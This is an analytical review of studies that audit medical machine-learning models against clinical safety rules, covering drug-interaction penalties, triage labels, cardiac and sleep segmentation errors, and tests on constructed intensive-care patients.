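| Source of the list | Average number of drugs | Interaction rate | Interacting pairs on an average list | Overlap with doctors |
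| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GAMENet paper:* doctors | 8.8 | 7.77% | 3 | |
| RETAIN | 16.7 | 7.97% | 10 | 0.417 |
| GAMENet without interaction data | 15.1 | 8.53% | 9 | 0.448 |
| GAMENet | 14.0 | 7.49% | 7 | 0.451 |
| *SafeDrug paper:* doctors | 11.4 | 8.08% | 5 | |
| RETAIN | 20.4 | 8.35% | 17 | 0.489 |
| GAMENet | 27.2 | 8.64% | 31 | 0.507 |
| SafeDrug | 19.9 | 5.89% | 11 | 0.521 |

A typical SafeDrug list contains about twice as many interacting pairs as a typical doctor's list, even though a smaller share of its pairs interact. This is because SafeDrug's lists are much longer, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length. Most of the models in the table do worse than SafeDrug.

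Yang and colleagues also measured how a stricter limit affects overlap with doctors' prescriptions. With the permitted rate set at 3%, the model's average list had about as many interacting pairs as a doctor's, and overlap fell from 0.521 to 0.496. With a limit of zero, the actual rate was 0.73% and overlap fell to 0.420. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since leaving out one drug of an interacting pair the doctor prescribed lowers the overlap.

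The GAMENet paper gives the example of a patient with a brain tumour. At the first visit, the doctors prescribed a painkiller and a cholesterol-lowering drug that the interaction table lists as a harmful pair. GAMENet recommended only the painkiller, and the scoring counted the omission of the other drug as a miss. At both visits, the doctors also prescribed another listed pair, an epilepsy drug and a mouth treatment. GAMENet recommended that pair too, which Shang and colleagues attribute to the trade-off between effectiveness and safety. The model seems to have learned this violation from the doctors' prescriptions despite the penalty for harmful pairs.

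Most of these comparisons change the model's design and the penalty together, so they cannot isolate the penalty's effect. Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, ran a cleaner test of their model, EviDrug, on three hospital databases. They continued training from the same partly trained model for equally long with and without the penalty. The penalty cut the interaction rate from 5.74% to 5.22% on MIMIC-IV, from 11.27% to 10.43% on the second database and from 12.60% to 11.81% on the third. These are relative reductions of 6% to 9%, and accuracy hardly changed.

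The loss of accuracy was small partly because Li and colleagues kept only versions that stayed within tight limits on accuracy and list length, then chose the one with the fewest interactions. With a strong fixed penalty, this procedure selected the starting model in all nine runs, presumably because every penalised version broke a limit. The experiment therefore shows how many interactions a developer can remove with little loss of accuracy, but not how many could be removed by accepting a larger loss. It also gives no interaction rate for the doctors' own prescriptions, so it can't show whether EviDrug's rate is better or worse than theirs. For patients who had been taking at least 11 kinds of drug, EviDrug's MIMIC-IV lists still contained 29 interacting pairs on average.

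Older models did no better in a more recent paper. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) reports drug-interaction rates of 7.27% to 7.73% on MIMIC-III for logistic regression, RETAIN, LEAP and GAMENet. These are close to the rates for doctors' prescriptions in the earlier papers, although LEAP's is well above its original 5.32%. When a model's rate varies this much between papers, small gaps between a model and the doctors are hard to interpret.

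The interaction list matters even more. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) reports rates of 18.75% for an existing model and 9.48% for its own on MIMIC-IV, while all 13 models in the EviDrug comparison had rates below 7% on the same dataset. Both papers took their interactions from TWOSIDES but filtered them differently, and both counted pairs of drug classes, such as "lipid-modifying agents", rather than pairs of individual drugs. Fan and colleagues point out that interactions happen between active ingredients, and one class can contain ingredients with very different risks. A flagged pair of classes may therefore be harmless for the two drugs the patient took, and two apparently unrelated classes may contain a dangerous pair.

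### How reliable the clinicians' labels are

Auditors can count how often clinicians broke a rule, but they need a second opinion to tell how often the clinicians were wrong. In the KATE triage study, three experts decided the correct triage level for the 729 test visits. They put 145 patients at level 2, meaning that the patients should not wait. Nurses had rated 57.9% of these patients as less urgent, compared with 20% for KATE. Across the whole sample, nurses rated urgency too low for about a fifth of patients and too high for another fifth.

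Ten test patients had low blood pressure. The nurses matched the experts' level for two of them, and KATE matched it for all ten. This is the closest the study comes to testing the blood pressure rule, but the sample is very small, and the comparison counts any wrong level as an error, so it does not give a violation rate.

Ivanov and colleagues compared versions of KATE trained with and without the experts' corrections to the nurses' labels, and found that the corrections raised accuracy by 6.75% overall and by 17.13% at level 2. So at least some of the uncorrected model's errors came from the nurses' labels. But the comparison between KATE and the nurses is not entirely fair, because the study's experts corrected KATE's training labels and also set the test answers. Mednition, which makes KATE, paid for the study, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors.

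Experts also disagree with each other. Each of the three matched the final level in only 71.5% to 77.6% of visits, even though they had helped set it. Some of the 800 visits first drawn for the test never got a level, because the notes had too little information or the experts could not agree.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines how such disagreement affects models. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. Agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.383, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. All eleven saw the same information, so facts missing from the record cannot explain why they differed.

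The researchers then trained one model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven on 2,600 cases from another intensive care database. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. One consultant had rated 10% of the training cases E and another 1.7%, and their models gave that rating to 11.2% and 1.5% of the new cases. The choice of consultant would largely determine how often a model raised the most serious alarm. Some of the disagreement between models probably comes from the very small training set of sixty cases rather than from the consultants.

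The usual remedy is to take a majority vote on each label, but this worked poorly. A model trained on the majority rating of all eleven consultants was tested on recognising patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there. It scored 0.254 on a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.438 when Sylolypavan and colleagues used only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. That filter selects for consistency, not safety, so a consultant who broke a rule in every case would be easy to imitate and would pass it.

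### When breaking the rule may be right

The main objection to these audits is that a coded rule can use only what is in the record, while the clinician saw the patient. A doctor may leave low blood pressure untreated because the patient is dying and has chosen comfort over further treatment. After some brain haemorrhages, arteries in the brain go into spasm, and doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. In both cases the audit would count good care as a hazard. Festor and colleagues raise these examples themselves and accept that clinicians probably made some of the hazardous decisions knowingly.

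The thresholds are also open to dispute. Doctors have no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure in these patients, and a mean pressure of 54 is hardly different from 56. Festor and colleagues used central venous pressure because the database had nothing better, but it is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs. *RES-MR* objects to applying one fixed drug-interaction penalty to everyone. A strong young patient with high blood pressure may tolerate aggressive treatment that would endanger a frail older one, so the same penalty can be too strict for one and too lenient for the other.

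Festor and colleagues reply that they limited the data to patients with sepsis and tried to exclude those from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. They argue that the remaining hazardous decisions should mostly reflect time pressure, limited resources and other factors outside the record. Expert clinicians refined the definitions of hazardous decisions over several rounds, and Festor and colleagues consider the decisions that meet them obviously dangerous. They also repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

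The reply on cut-offs is fairly convincing, since the program's advantage did not depend on a single cut-off. The reply on missing facts is weaker. Some dying patients remained in the data, as the paper acknowledges, and the study did not include a review of individual charts to find out how many decisions had a good reason. A rate of 53.7% could mean that clinicians often neglect very low blood pressure, or that the rule misses a common, legitimate reason for waiting. The link with milder illness is consistent with the second explanation, but busy staff might also overlook patients who seem well.

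Missing facts also affect the comparison between clinicians and the model. Suppose 100 patients have identical records showing low blood pressure, but 50 of them have a good, unrecorded reason to go without treatment. Clinicians who know the reasons treat only the other 50. They make no mistakes, yet the audit counts 50 violations. A model that sees only the records cannot tell the two groups apart. If it recommends treatment for all 100, the audit counts no violations, but the model is wrong for the 50 who should go without treatment. If it recommends treatment for none, as a model that follows the most common label might, it is wrong for the 50 who need treatment. A model with fewer violations than the clinicians is therefore not necessarily safer, and a clinician's good reason for breaking the rule does not justify the same omission by a model that lacked that information.

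Sepsis treatment is also harder to audit because each decision affects the patient's next measurements. The audit measures what the AI Clinician would do for patients whom doctors have treated up to that point. If the program had chosen the treatments from the start, more or fewer patients might have reached a mean pressure below 55, and the stored records cannot show which.

Totals also don't show where a model's violations came from. The clinicians' 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician's 20,079 could overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Measuring the overlap requires a count of the cases in which the clinician followed the rule and the model did not.

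## Record audits in which the labels follow the rule and the model breaks it

If every label obeys a safety rule, a model cannot have learned to break the rule by copying the labels. Researchers have counted violations under roughly these conditions for cancer risk groups and heart scans, and under looser conditions for sleep recordings and chest X-rays. The heart scans give the best evidence because experts drew the labels in a way that almost guarantees they follow the rules. Methods that agreed with an expert's outline about as well as a second expert does still produced impossible anatomy in 5% to 30% of images.

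### Womb cancer and the POLE rule

European guidelines sort cancers of the womb lining into four risk groups. Dai and colleagues coded the POLE rule, which makes a tumour with a POLE mutation low-risk however aggressive it looks. They also coded a rule that puts tumours with an abnormal p53 gene in the high-risk group. Earliest-stage tumours that have not grown into the muscle of the womb are an exception to the p53 rule and count as high-intermediate risk.

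Dai and colleagues retrained three existing model designs that combine several types of data. Each model predicted the risk group of 541 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection of tumour images and genetic data. Of these patients, 224 met a trigger.

| Model | Data used | Accuracy | Highest violation rate this accuracy allows | Reported violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
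| TransMME | Tissue images, molecular data, clinical records | 90.4% | 23% | 6.4% |
| MCAT | Tissue images, molecular data | 89.3% | 26% | 7.8% |
| Porpoise | Tissue images, molecular data | 88.6% | 28% | 7.1% |

The fourth column is the $e/p$ limit, the overall error rate divided by the share of patients who met a trigger (41%). The limit is useless for the POLE rule alone, because only 48 patients had the mutation and even TransMME made about 52 errors. TransMME could have been wrong about all 48 and still scored 90.4%. The formula gives a limit of 108% for TransMME and more for the other two.

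The violation rates of 6.4% to 7.8% correspond to about 14 to 17 of the 224 patients. Dai and colleagues do not report how many of those patients had POLE mutations, although the POLE rule is their main example. The models could therefore have broken that rule for anywhere from none to roughly a third of the patients it covers.

They call such failures a "logic blind spot", meaning that a model does well on average but fails where a rare finding should decide the case. The totals do not show one, since TransMME was wrong less often for patients who met a trigger (6.4%) than for the others (about 12%, by subtraction). A blind spot could still exist among the POLE patients, because most of the trigger group had abnormal p53, and those tumours usually look as aggressive as their classification under the rule.

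### Where the cancer labels came from

The $e/p$ limit holds only if the labels follow the rules, and Dai and colleagues don't say explicitly how they produced the TCGA labels. The evidence suggests they applied the guidelines. They write that nearly all patients with POLE mutations share one label "after guideline mapping", as do nearly all those with abnormal p53. When they cut the guideline material in their system to little more than the coded rules, the system still classified all these patients correctly. That would be surprising if doctors had chosen the risk groups case by case. The doctors who treated these patients could hardly have used the POLE rule, because TCGA published its analysis of this cancer in 2013 and the guidelines behind the rules date from 2021 and 2022.

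So the labels were probably generated by a rule, not taken from clinicians' decisions or patient outcomes. This makes the violations more striking in one respect, because the models did not fully learn the rule even from labels that followed it. But the study cannot show how the same models would behave if trained on labels from clinicians, who may break the rule themselves.

### Was the mutation outweighed or hard to see?

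Dai and colleagues say the violations occur because the mutation is rare and image evidence is abundant. In their example, a conventional model rated a patient's tumour high risk when it had the mutation but looked like serous carcinoma, an aggressive type.

Dai and colleagues do not test this explanation directly. One test would be to change how the tissue looks while keeping the mutation, and see whether the prediction changes. They did add contradictory high-risk tissue findings for all 48 POLE patients, but in their own system, where a coded rule determines the prediction, and no prediction changed. They also did not try giving rare cases more weight in training, which should help if rarity is the cause.

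The models' inputs may also not have shown the mutation clearly. Dai and colleagues' system reads POLE status directly from the record when it is there, whereas the three models received numerical summaries of the molecular data. To test this explanation, Dai and colleagues gave the models each tumour's molecular subtype, which includes POLE status. The violation rate fell from 7.8% to 3.3% for MCAT and from 7.1% to 1.4% for Porpoise in versions with a mechanism for weighing the new input.

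That suggests missing information caused much of the problem, but accuracy also fell, to about 71% in both models. When Dai and colleagues appended the subtype to TransMME's molecular input as four numbers, its accuracy dropped from 90.4% to 46.1%. A well-trained model should not lose that much accuracy when given four more informative numbers. They kept the original training settings, which may no longer have suited the enlarged models. I therefore don't put much weight on this test, and the cause of the violations remains open.

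### Adding a rule layer

The paper's own system, EndoGov, separates reading the evidence from deciding what to do with it. Three modules report the tissue findings, the molecular subtype and clinical facts such as the stage. A program then checks these reports against the coded rules, and if an overriding rule applies, that rule's result is final. Overriding rules settled 279 of the 541 cases. For the rest, EndoGov uses the guideline's risk table, with help from the language model GPT-4o in unclear cases.

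EndoGov's accuracy was 94.3%, and its reported violation rate was 0.93%. The violations occurred in two patients with abnormal p53, to whom the program wrongly applied the exception for early tumours. Replacing GPT-4o with either of two open models lowered accuracy, in one case to 79.1%, but did not change the violation rate, because the language model does not influence the overriding rules.

The 0.93% counts only failures that happened after the trigger reached the rules. Dai and colleagues separately checked 212 patients with a POLE or p53 trigger and found that the molecular module had missed it in 11. Five of the 11 were assigned the wrong risk group, an end-to-end failure rate of 2.4%. This check left out 12 borderline cases, including the two violations above. Adding those cases back gives about seven failures in 224 patients, or 3%. This is a fairer comparison with the three models'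 rates of 6.4% to 7.8%, which already include any failure to detect the trigger.

Missed triggers were a bigger problem in a group of 95 patients from another American collection, CPTAC. EndoGov's accuracy there was 84.2%, and in 14 of its 15 errors it assigned a high-risk patient to too low a risk group. It classified only 5 of the 20 patients with abnormal p53 correctly. For the other 15, the molecular module had reported a different subtype, so the p53 rule was never triggered.

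The CPTAC labels come from the same guideline tables as EndoGov's rules, so the test is partly circular, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The TCGA labels probably have the same origin. Given correct inputs, a rule system will match such labels except where its coded rules differ from the rules that produced them. EndoGov's four-point lead over TransMME is therefore little evidence that it would serve patients better. Survival data are a more independent check. Among 537 TCGA patients, each step up in EndoGov's risk group was associated with about twice the hazard of death. But guideline risk groups should predict survival anyway, and the study has no such analysis for the other models.

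A glaucoma study had both problems, missed findings and circular labels. *Auto-GlaKG* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied ten fixed rules to seven signs of the disease in photographs of the retina. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With annotated signs as input, the rules reached a perfect AUC of 1.000. When a network had to read the signs from the photographs, the AUC fell to 0.953, about the same as for an ordinary image classifier without rules. The perfect score means little because the annotations came from AI-generated descriptions that closely track the diagnosis.

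### Anatomically impossible hearts

The rules for heart scans apply to every image, so the failures cannot be explained by how rarely a rule is triggered. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to the left chamber, the right chamber, the heart muscle or the background. It learns from outlines that experts drew, which are clinician labels in the strict sense.

Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, collected the outputs of 11 methods, most of them neural networks, on MRI scans of 50 patients. They tested each of the 1,076 images against 16 anatomical criteria. An image failed if, for instance, a structure had a hole in it or appeared twice, the right chamber was detached from the muscle, or the left chamber touched the right chamber or the background. Some criteria need a cut-off, such as how far a shape may depart from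 a circle, and they set these on the training data so that no clinically relevant expert outline would fail. A network that fails is therefore very unlikely to have learned the violation from the experts' outlines.

The usual score for such networks is the Dice index, which compares the network's area $A$ with the expert's area $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. When two experts outline the same heart, their outlines score about 0.90 against each other. The table lists seven of the 11 methods, most of which are named after a developer.

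| Method | Average Dice | Images with impossible anatomy | Share of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isensee | 0.926 | 128 | 12% |
| Khened | 0.915 | 55 | 5% |
| Zotti | 0.910 | 82 | 8% |
| Wolterink | 0.907 | 324 | 30% |
| ACNN | 0.892 | 139 | 13% |
| Grinias | 0.835 | 89 | 8% |
| Yang | 0.800 | 572 | 53% |

Dice overlap is a poor guide to how many anatomically impossible images a method produces. Isensee has the best overlap but more than twice as many impossible images as Khened. Zotti and Wolterink have almost the same overlap, but Wolterink produces four times as many impossible images. Grinias, an older kind of method that doesn't use a neural network, traces hearts much less accurately than Wolterink but produces far fewer impossible images. Even 55 impossible images average about one per patient, though they may be concentrated in a few difficult scans.

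This is probably because common training losses count wrong pixels or measure overlap, and neither depends much on where the wrong pixels are. If the heart muscle covers 1,000 pixels in the expert's outline and the network misses ten, the Dice index is 0.995 whether those ten are scattered along the edge or form a gap through the wall that opens the left chamber to the lung. Every training outline shows an unbroken wall, but a gap adds almost nothing to the loss. ACNN is also trained towards typical heart shapes, but it still failed on 13% of images.

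Painchaud and colleagues found fewer failures on ultrasound. They applied 12 criteria to 2,000 images from 500 patients, in which one senior cardiologist had outlined the heart. Four neural networks had Dice scores of 0.915 to 0.923 and produced impossible anatomy in 1.3% to 4.2% of images. An older automatic method that fits a smooth surface to the heart had a lower Dice score, 0.868, but produced impossible anatomy in only 0.6% of images, presumably because a smooth surface rarely has holes.

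It is less clear how much these failures matter to patients. Doctors use the outlines mainly to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood a chamber pumps out with each beat. When Painchaud and colleagues replaced every impossible shape with a similar valid one, Isensee's average error for the left chamber rose only from 2.16 to 2.20 percentage points. They argue that absurd outlines are still harmful because clinicians will stop trusting the measurements. That seems right, but lost trust is a different harm from a wrong measurement.

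A valid shape can also be in the wrong place. *rNCA* (2025) used scans from the same MRI collection to test a network called TEDS-Net, which started from a correct heart shape and only stretched it to fit each image. All of its outlines had the right structure, but they often did not line up with the heart.

Overlap scores have stayed high in newer work. *How good nnU-Net for Segmenting Cardiac MRI* (2024) tested nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on this collection. On images of the heart at its fullest, one version scored 0.965 for the left chamber, 0.942 for the right chamber and 0.897 for the muscle. These scores don't measure how often nnU-Net draws an anatomically impossible heart, since overlap was only loosely related to correct anatomy in the earlier methods.

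Expert outlines do not always follow anatomical rules either. *Preserving Cardiac Integrity* (2024) notes that the outlines in its whole-heart scans do not strictly satisfy the constraint its method enforces, especially on MRI, where the pixels can be large. A network trained on such outlines could learn some of its violations from them.

### Unlikely sleep sequences

Sleep experts label each short stretch of a recording, usually 30 seconds, as waking, REM sleep (when most vivid dreams occur) or non-REM sleep. Healthy sleepers rarely go straight from waking to REM sleep, or from REM to non-REM sleep. But going straight from waking to REM sleep is a diagnostic sign of narcolepsy, so a model that never detected it would also be unsafe.

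In *StageGuard*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted how often two neighbouring stretches formed one of these rare sequences. The rate was 2.1% in the experts' labels and 3.6% to 12.3% in the output of six networks trained on such labels. The data came from brain and muscle recordings of 16 mice, heart and breathing recordings of 25 people, and radar monitoring of 32 people.

The experts' labels also break the rule sometimes, but a network that reproduced the experts' habits would have stayed near 2.1%. The lowest network rates are not very worrying, since Wang and colleagues cite a range of 2% to 4% among human scorers, but the higher rates are well above that range. The rates also understate how often a change of stage is of a rare kind, because most neighbouring stretches show no change. In the mouse data, the most accurate network, U-Sleep, changed stage between 13% of neighbouring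 stretches, and 3.8% formed a rare sequence, so about three in ten of its stage changes were of a rare kind.

Unlike in the heart scans, the more accurate networks mostly had fewer rare sequences. Accuracy on the mouse data varied little across the six networks, from 89.3% to 91.6%, but the rate of rare sequences varied more than twofold, from 8.7% down to 3.8%. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 15% of the training labels, U-Sleep's rate rose from 3.8% to 8.9%. Inconsistent labels can therefore make a network break a rule more often, even if no labeller meant to break it.

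These errors can distort research findings. People with moderate or severe sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing) slept 25 minutes less than people without it according to the experts' labels, but 15 minutes less according to U-Sleep's output. The difference was 22 minutes after Wang and colleagues discouraged rare sequences and very short stages, although these groups contained only 5 and 12 people.

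The correction may go too far, since it cut rare sequences to between 0.1% and 0.8%, well below the experts' rate. Wang and colleagues report that the corrected system still finds 91% of the rare transitions that experts marked, which is hard to reconcile with how few its output contains.

### Contradictory X-ray findings

A chest X-ray model's predictions contradict each other if they include a finding but no abnormality in the part of the chest where that finding must be. In *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Moon, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models to predict 54 labels at three levels (regions, sub-regions and findings) and scored how consistent the predictions were across levels. Models trained without a penalty for contradictions scored about 92% to 93%, which implies contradictions in 7% to 8% of cases. Models trained with the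 penalty scored between 93% and 98%, depending on the penalty's strength. Used alone at full strength, the penalty gave the best consistency but lowered accuracy on findings from 91.95% to 90.40%.

These figures are weak evidence of real contradictions. Moon and colleagues count a prediction as consistent only if the model flags every place where the finding could occur. A correct report of pneumonia in the left lung alone would fail, because the model has not flagged the right lung. Correct labels would often fail for the same reason, so some of the apparent contradictions may be accurate readings.

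## Tests on constructed patients and single-measurement changes

Record audits can only test a model on patients a hospital has already treated. Researchers have to construct patients to see how a model responds to rarer cases, or to the same patient made slightly sicker. Models that predict death in intensive care missed most constructed patients with dangerous vital signs. Some of these misses are not errors, because some of the patients could not exist and some odd-looking predictions are true of patients who receive treatment. In one large test, a language model nearly always raised its risk estimate when a patient got worse, but in a smaller test the result depended on the prompt.

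### Building the missing patients

Developers usually set aside 10% to 15% of their records for testing. In a MIMIC-III dataset for predicting death in hospital, 13.2% of 21,139 stays ended in death, so a 15% test set would include about 420 deaths from all causes. Few, if any, of those patients will have had very slow breathing for two days. The records also don't contain the altered copies of patients that a monotonicity test needs.

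Testers can fill these gaps by taking a real patient with healthy values and moving one vital sign through its whole range, or by moving several into dangerous ranges together. They can also search with gradient ascent, which repeatedly calculates and makes the small change to a patient's data that would most increase the model's error. For language models, testers write pairs of short case descriptions, called vignettes, in which the second patient is sicker.

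The same constructed patients can test two kinds of rule, and a model may satisfy one and violate the other. A model that doesn't use blood glucose never lowers its risk estimate when glucose worsens, so it obeys the monotonicity rule for glucose, but it misses every patient whose only problem is dangerously low glucose. A model that passes all these tests may still fail on an untested patient, and only a proof covering all inputs could rule that out.

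### Intensive care models that missed dangerous vital signs

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such test in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. Their main task was to predict from 48 hours of measurements whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital. They trained models on the MIMIC-III data and on 30,681 stays from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. They also trained models to predict five-year survival for 248,751 breast cancer patients and 205,555 lung cancer patients from SEER, an American cancer registry. All these models were trained on patient outcomes, not clinicians' labels.

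For the intensive care tests, Pias and colleagues altered the records of five real survivors with healthy values to make 177,495 cases. In 126,950 of these, six vital signs were abnormal at once. They also used gradient ascent from three more survivors to add 12 cases in which the patient deteriorated over the 48 hours. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, including those 12. The rest were labelled using published normal ranges, on the principle that a patient whose vital signs stay in a critical range should get a high predicted risk of death. Nearly all the cases are variations on five people, so the total is less impressive than it looks.

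The table shows how many cases three of the MIMIC-III models detected. The LSTM is a neural network that reads the measurements hour by hour, and the channel-wise LSTM is a larger version that processes each measurement separately before combining them.

| Constructed patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vital sign in the danger zone | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
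| Several vital signs in the danger zone | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign deteriorating | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs deteriorating | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In its headline result, the paper reports that the mortality models missed 66% of "injuries", but it does not specify which tests this covers. Elsewhere it uses "injuries" for cases of impaired consciousness. The averages in the table imply similar miss rates, 67% for one abnormal vital sign and 60% for several.

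No model was best throughout. The channel-wise LSTM did worst with one abnormal vital sign and best with several. Logistic regression did about as well as the LSTM with one, but by far the worst with several. When all six vital signs were dangerously high, logistic regression gave every constructed patient a *lower* risk than the healthy patient it was based on. Thirteen of the model's 17 measurements had negative weights, so a higher temperature, for instance, reduced the predicted risk. The LSTM's lead on deteriorating patients is partly due to the test's design, because the search followed the LSTM's own gradients towards its alarm level. Its average risks for the cases it caught were 0.22 to 0.23, at or just above the alarm level of 0.22.

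The next table shows which dangerous values clearly raised the predicted risk when only that vital sign changed.

| Vital sign | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathing rate | one end only | high | neither (0.05 when high) |
| Temperature | one end only | low | neither (at most 0.08 when low) |
| Glucose | high | neither | neither |
| Diastolic pressure | low | neither | slight, one end only |
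| Systolic pressure | one end only | low and high | slight, one end only |
| Oxygen saturation (only low is dangerous) | low | no response | no response |

Most vital signs are dangerous when too high or too low, so the right risk curve is U-shaped. Logistic regression cannot produce one because each of its weights can only raise or only lower the predicted risk as a measurement increases. The LSTM could, but did so only for systolic pressure. Pias and colleagues found that most of its units barely responded to glucose or diastolic pressure, so lowering the alarm threshold would not have helped much with those two.

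A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, responded more than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever. Among the tree-based models, random forest responded well to most vital signs, while AdaBoost and XGBoost, which KATE also uses, hardly responded. This is expected of trees with no split at extreme values.

The clearest violation of a monotonicity rule involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye opening, speech and movement, with lower scores for worse responses. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.58 for a patient with normal eye opening and speech and a movement score of 3 out of 6. When the movement score was lowered to 1, the predicted risk fell to 0.01.

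### Why resampling did not help

Deaths are rare in the intensive care data, so Pias and colleagues tried giving them more weight in training. Two methods, SMOTE and AdaSyn, created extra examples of patients who died by blending existing ones. A third, reweighting, made errors on patients who died count for more. None of the three helped consistently. With SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low risks to patients with critically high breathing rate, temperature or systolic pressure. AdaSyn improved the LSTM's response to high systolic pressure but did poorly in the other tests, and reweighting made little difference.

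The reason is that the records lack patients with extreme measurements, as well as deaths. Most vital signs cluster near the middle of their range, and patients who died had values fairly similar to those of survivors. A blend of two patients with ordinary temperatures also has an ordinary temperature, so blending cannot produce the missing cases.

### Cancer labels that the data contradict

The breast cancer network looked just as unresponsive. It raised no alarm at any tumour size, or for any of 816 constructed patients with the two lesser degrees of lymph node spread. But it raised an alarm for 74.4% of constructed patients with the most extensive spread, and for at least 90% when tumour size, lymph node spread and grade (how abnormal the cells look) were all severe.

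These results are less worrying than the intensive care ones because many of the test labels are doubtful. Pias and colleagues held that the model should predict death within five years for every constructed patient with a grade of 2 or above. But in the registry, 81% of patients with grade 3 tumours (66,121 of 81,749) survived that long. When they changed survivors' records to grade 3, the network raised an alarm for 7.4%. They counted the other 92.6% as failures, though the network was probably right about most of those patients.

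The lung cancer network raised alarms for far more cases, 80.1% of the tumour-size cases and 92.9% of the lymph node cases. This is weak evidence that it is a better model, because 84% of the lung cancer patients in the data died, so predicting death was usually correct.

### What carries over to models trained on clinician labels

Much of the problem comes from the inputs. If very slow breathing rarely appears in the records, a model has little chance to learn about it from any label, and resampling should fail for the same reason.

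Very low blood pressure predicts a nurse's triage label more reliably than it predicts death. Many patients with very low blood pressure survive, but a triage nurse who sees a systolic pressure of 60 will almost always choose an urgent level. A model trained on clinicians' labels may therefore do better on threshold rules than the mortality models did, at least where clinicians follow the rule themselves. KATE assigned the correct level to all ten of its test patients with low blood pressure, which is consistent with this, but ten patients are weak evidence.

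### When the forbidden curve is true

A model can break a monotonicity rule and still describe its data correctly. The standard example is a pneumonia model from Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained it on 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, so this too is an outcome label. The aim was to admit patients at high risk of death and treat those at low risk at home. The model predicts the probability of death $p$ by adding up a separate term for each of 46 facts about the patient, plus terms for a few pairs of facts:

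$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A reader can plot each $f_j$ as a curve and see how the predicted risk changes with one measurement, without constructing any patients. In the curve for asthma, having asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

In a mid-1990s project, a simpler system had learned the same pattern as an explicit rule. According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana's 2017 AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, is more cautious, saying that the doctors thought the rule was "probably" a true pattern and that such patients were probably admitted at once. The explanation is convincing, but it rests on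 the doctors' judgement and was not tested by experiment.

What the model learns is the risk under the care that patients actually received. If $t$ stands for the treatment,

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, t)$$

A hospital deciding who can go home needs to know each patient's risk *if sent home*, which is only one part of that sum. Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% in intensive care, and that 12% of other patients would die at home but only 8% on an ordinary ward. If all the patients with asthma go to intensive care and all the others go to the ward, the recorded death rates are 5% and 8%. A model that predicts those rates is accurate, but a hospital that used it to send home the lowest-risk patients would start with the patients with asthma, who most need to stay.

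Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on what the model is for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what happens to patients under normal care. Caruana's slides list other findings that lowered the predicted risk, including a history of heart disease. Caruana and colleagues had suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained similar results for chronic lung disease and chest pain.

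The usual repair is to set the asthma term to zero or make it positive by hand. Retraining under a monotonicity rule could have a similar effect. But the records don't contain the correct value, because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) removed the term, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, and describes this as conservative because their real risk may be higher. In the 1990s project, the researchers decided not to use their more accurate neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned.

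The same argument explains some of the mortality models' misses, but not many. Intensive care staff correct low glucose quickly, so patients with one low reading may be at little extra risk. But most of the constructed patients had dangerous values for the full 48 hours, so any treatment had evidently failed. Treatment also can't easily explain why a worse movement score lowered the predicted risk from 0.58 to 0.01.

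Models trained on clinicians' labels should be less prone to the asthma error if clinicians assign the labels before treatment begins. A triage nurse who worries about asthma chooses a more urgent level, so the label correctly links asthma to higher risk. Labels recorded after treatment could bring the error back. If a doctor rates a patient as stable once the drugs have worked, the model learns that the condition is mild.

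### Patients who could not exist

Changing one measurement at a time can produce patients who could not exist. Systolic pressure must be higher than diastolic pressure, the low point between heartbeats. If a tester keeps lowering systolic pressure while holding diastolic pressure at a healthy value, systolic eventually falls below diastolic. The coma-scale tests used every combination of scores, including a patient who never opens the eyes or moves but talks normally. The LSTM gave this patient a higher chance of survival than one with slightly better eye and movement scores. Pias and colleagues count this as an error, but the right answer is hard to determine.

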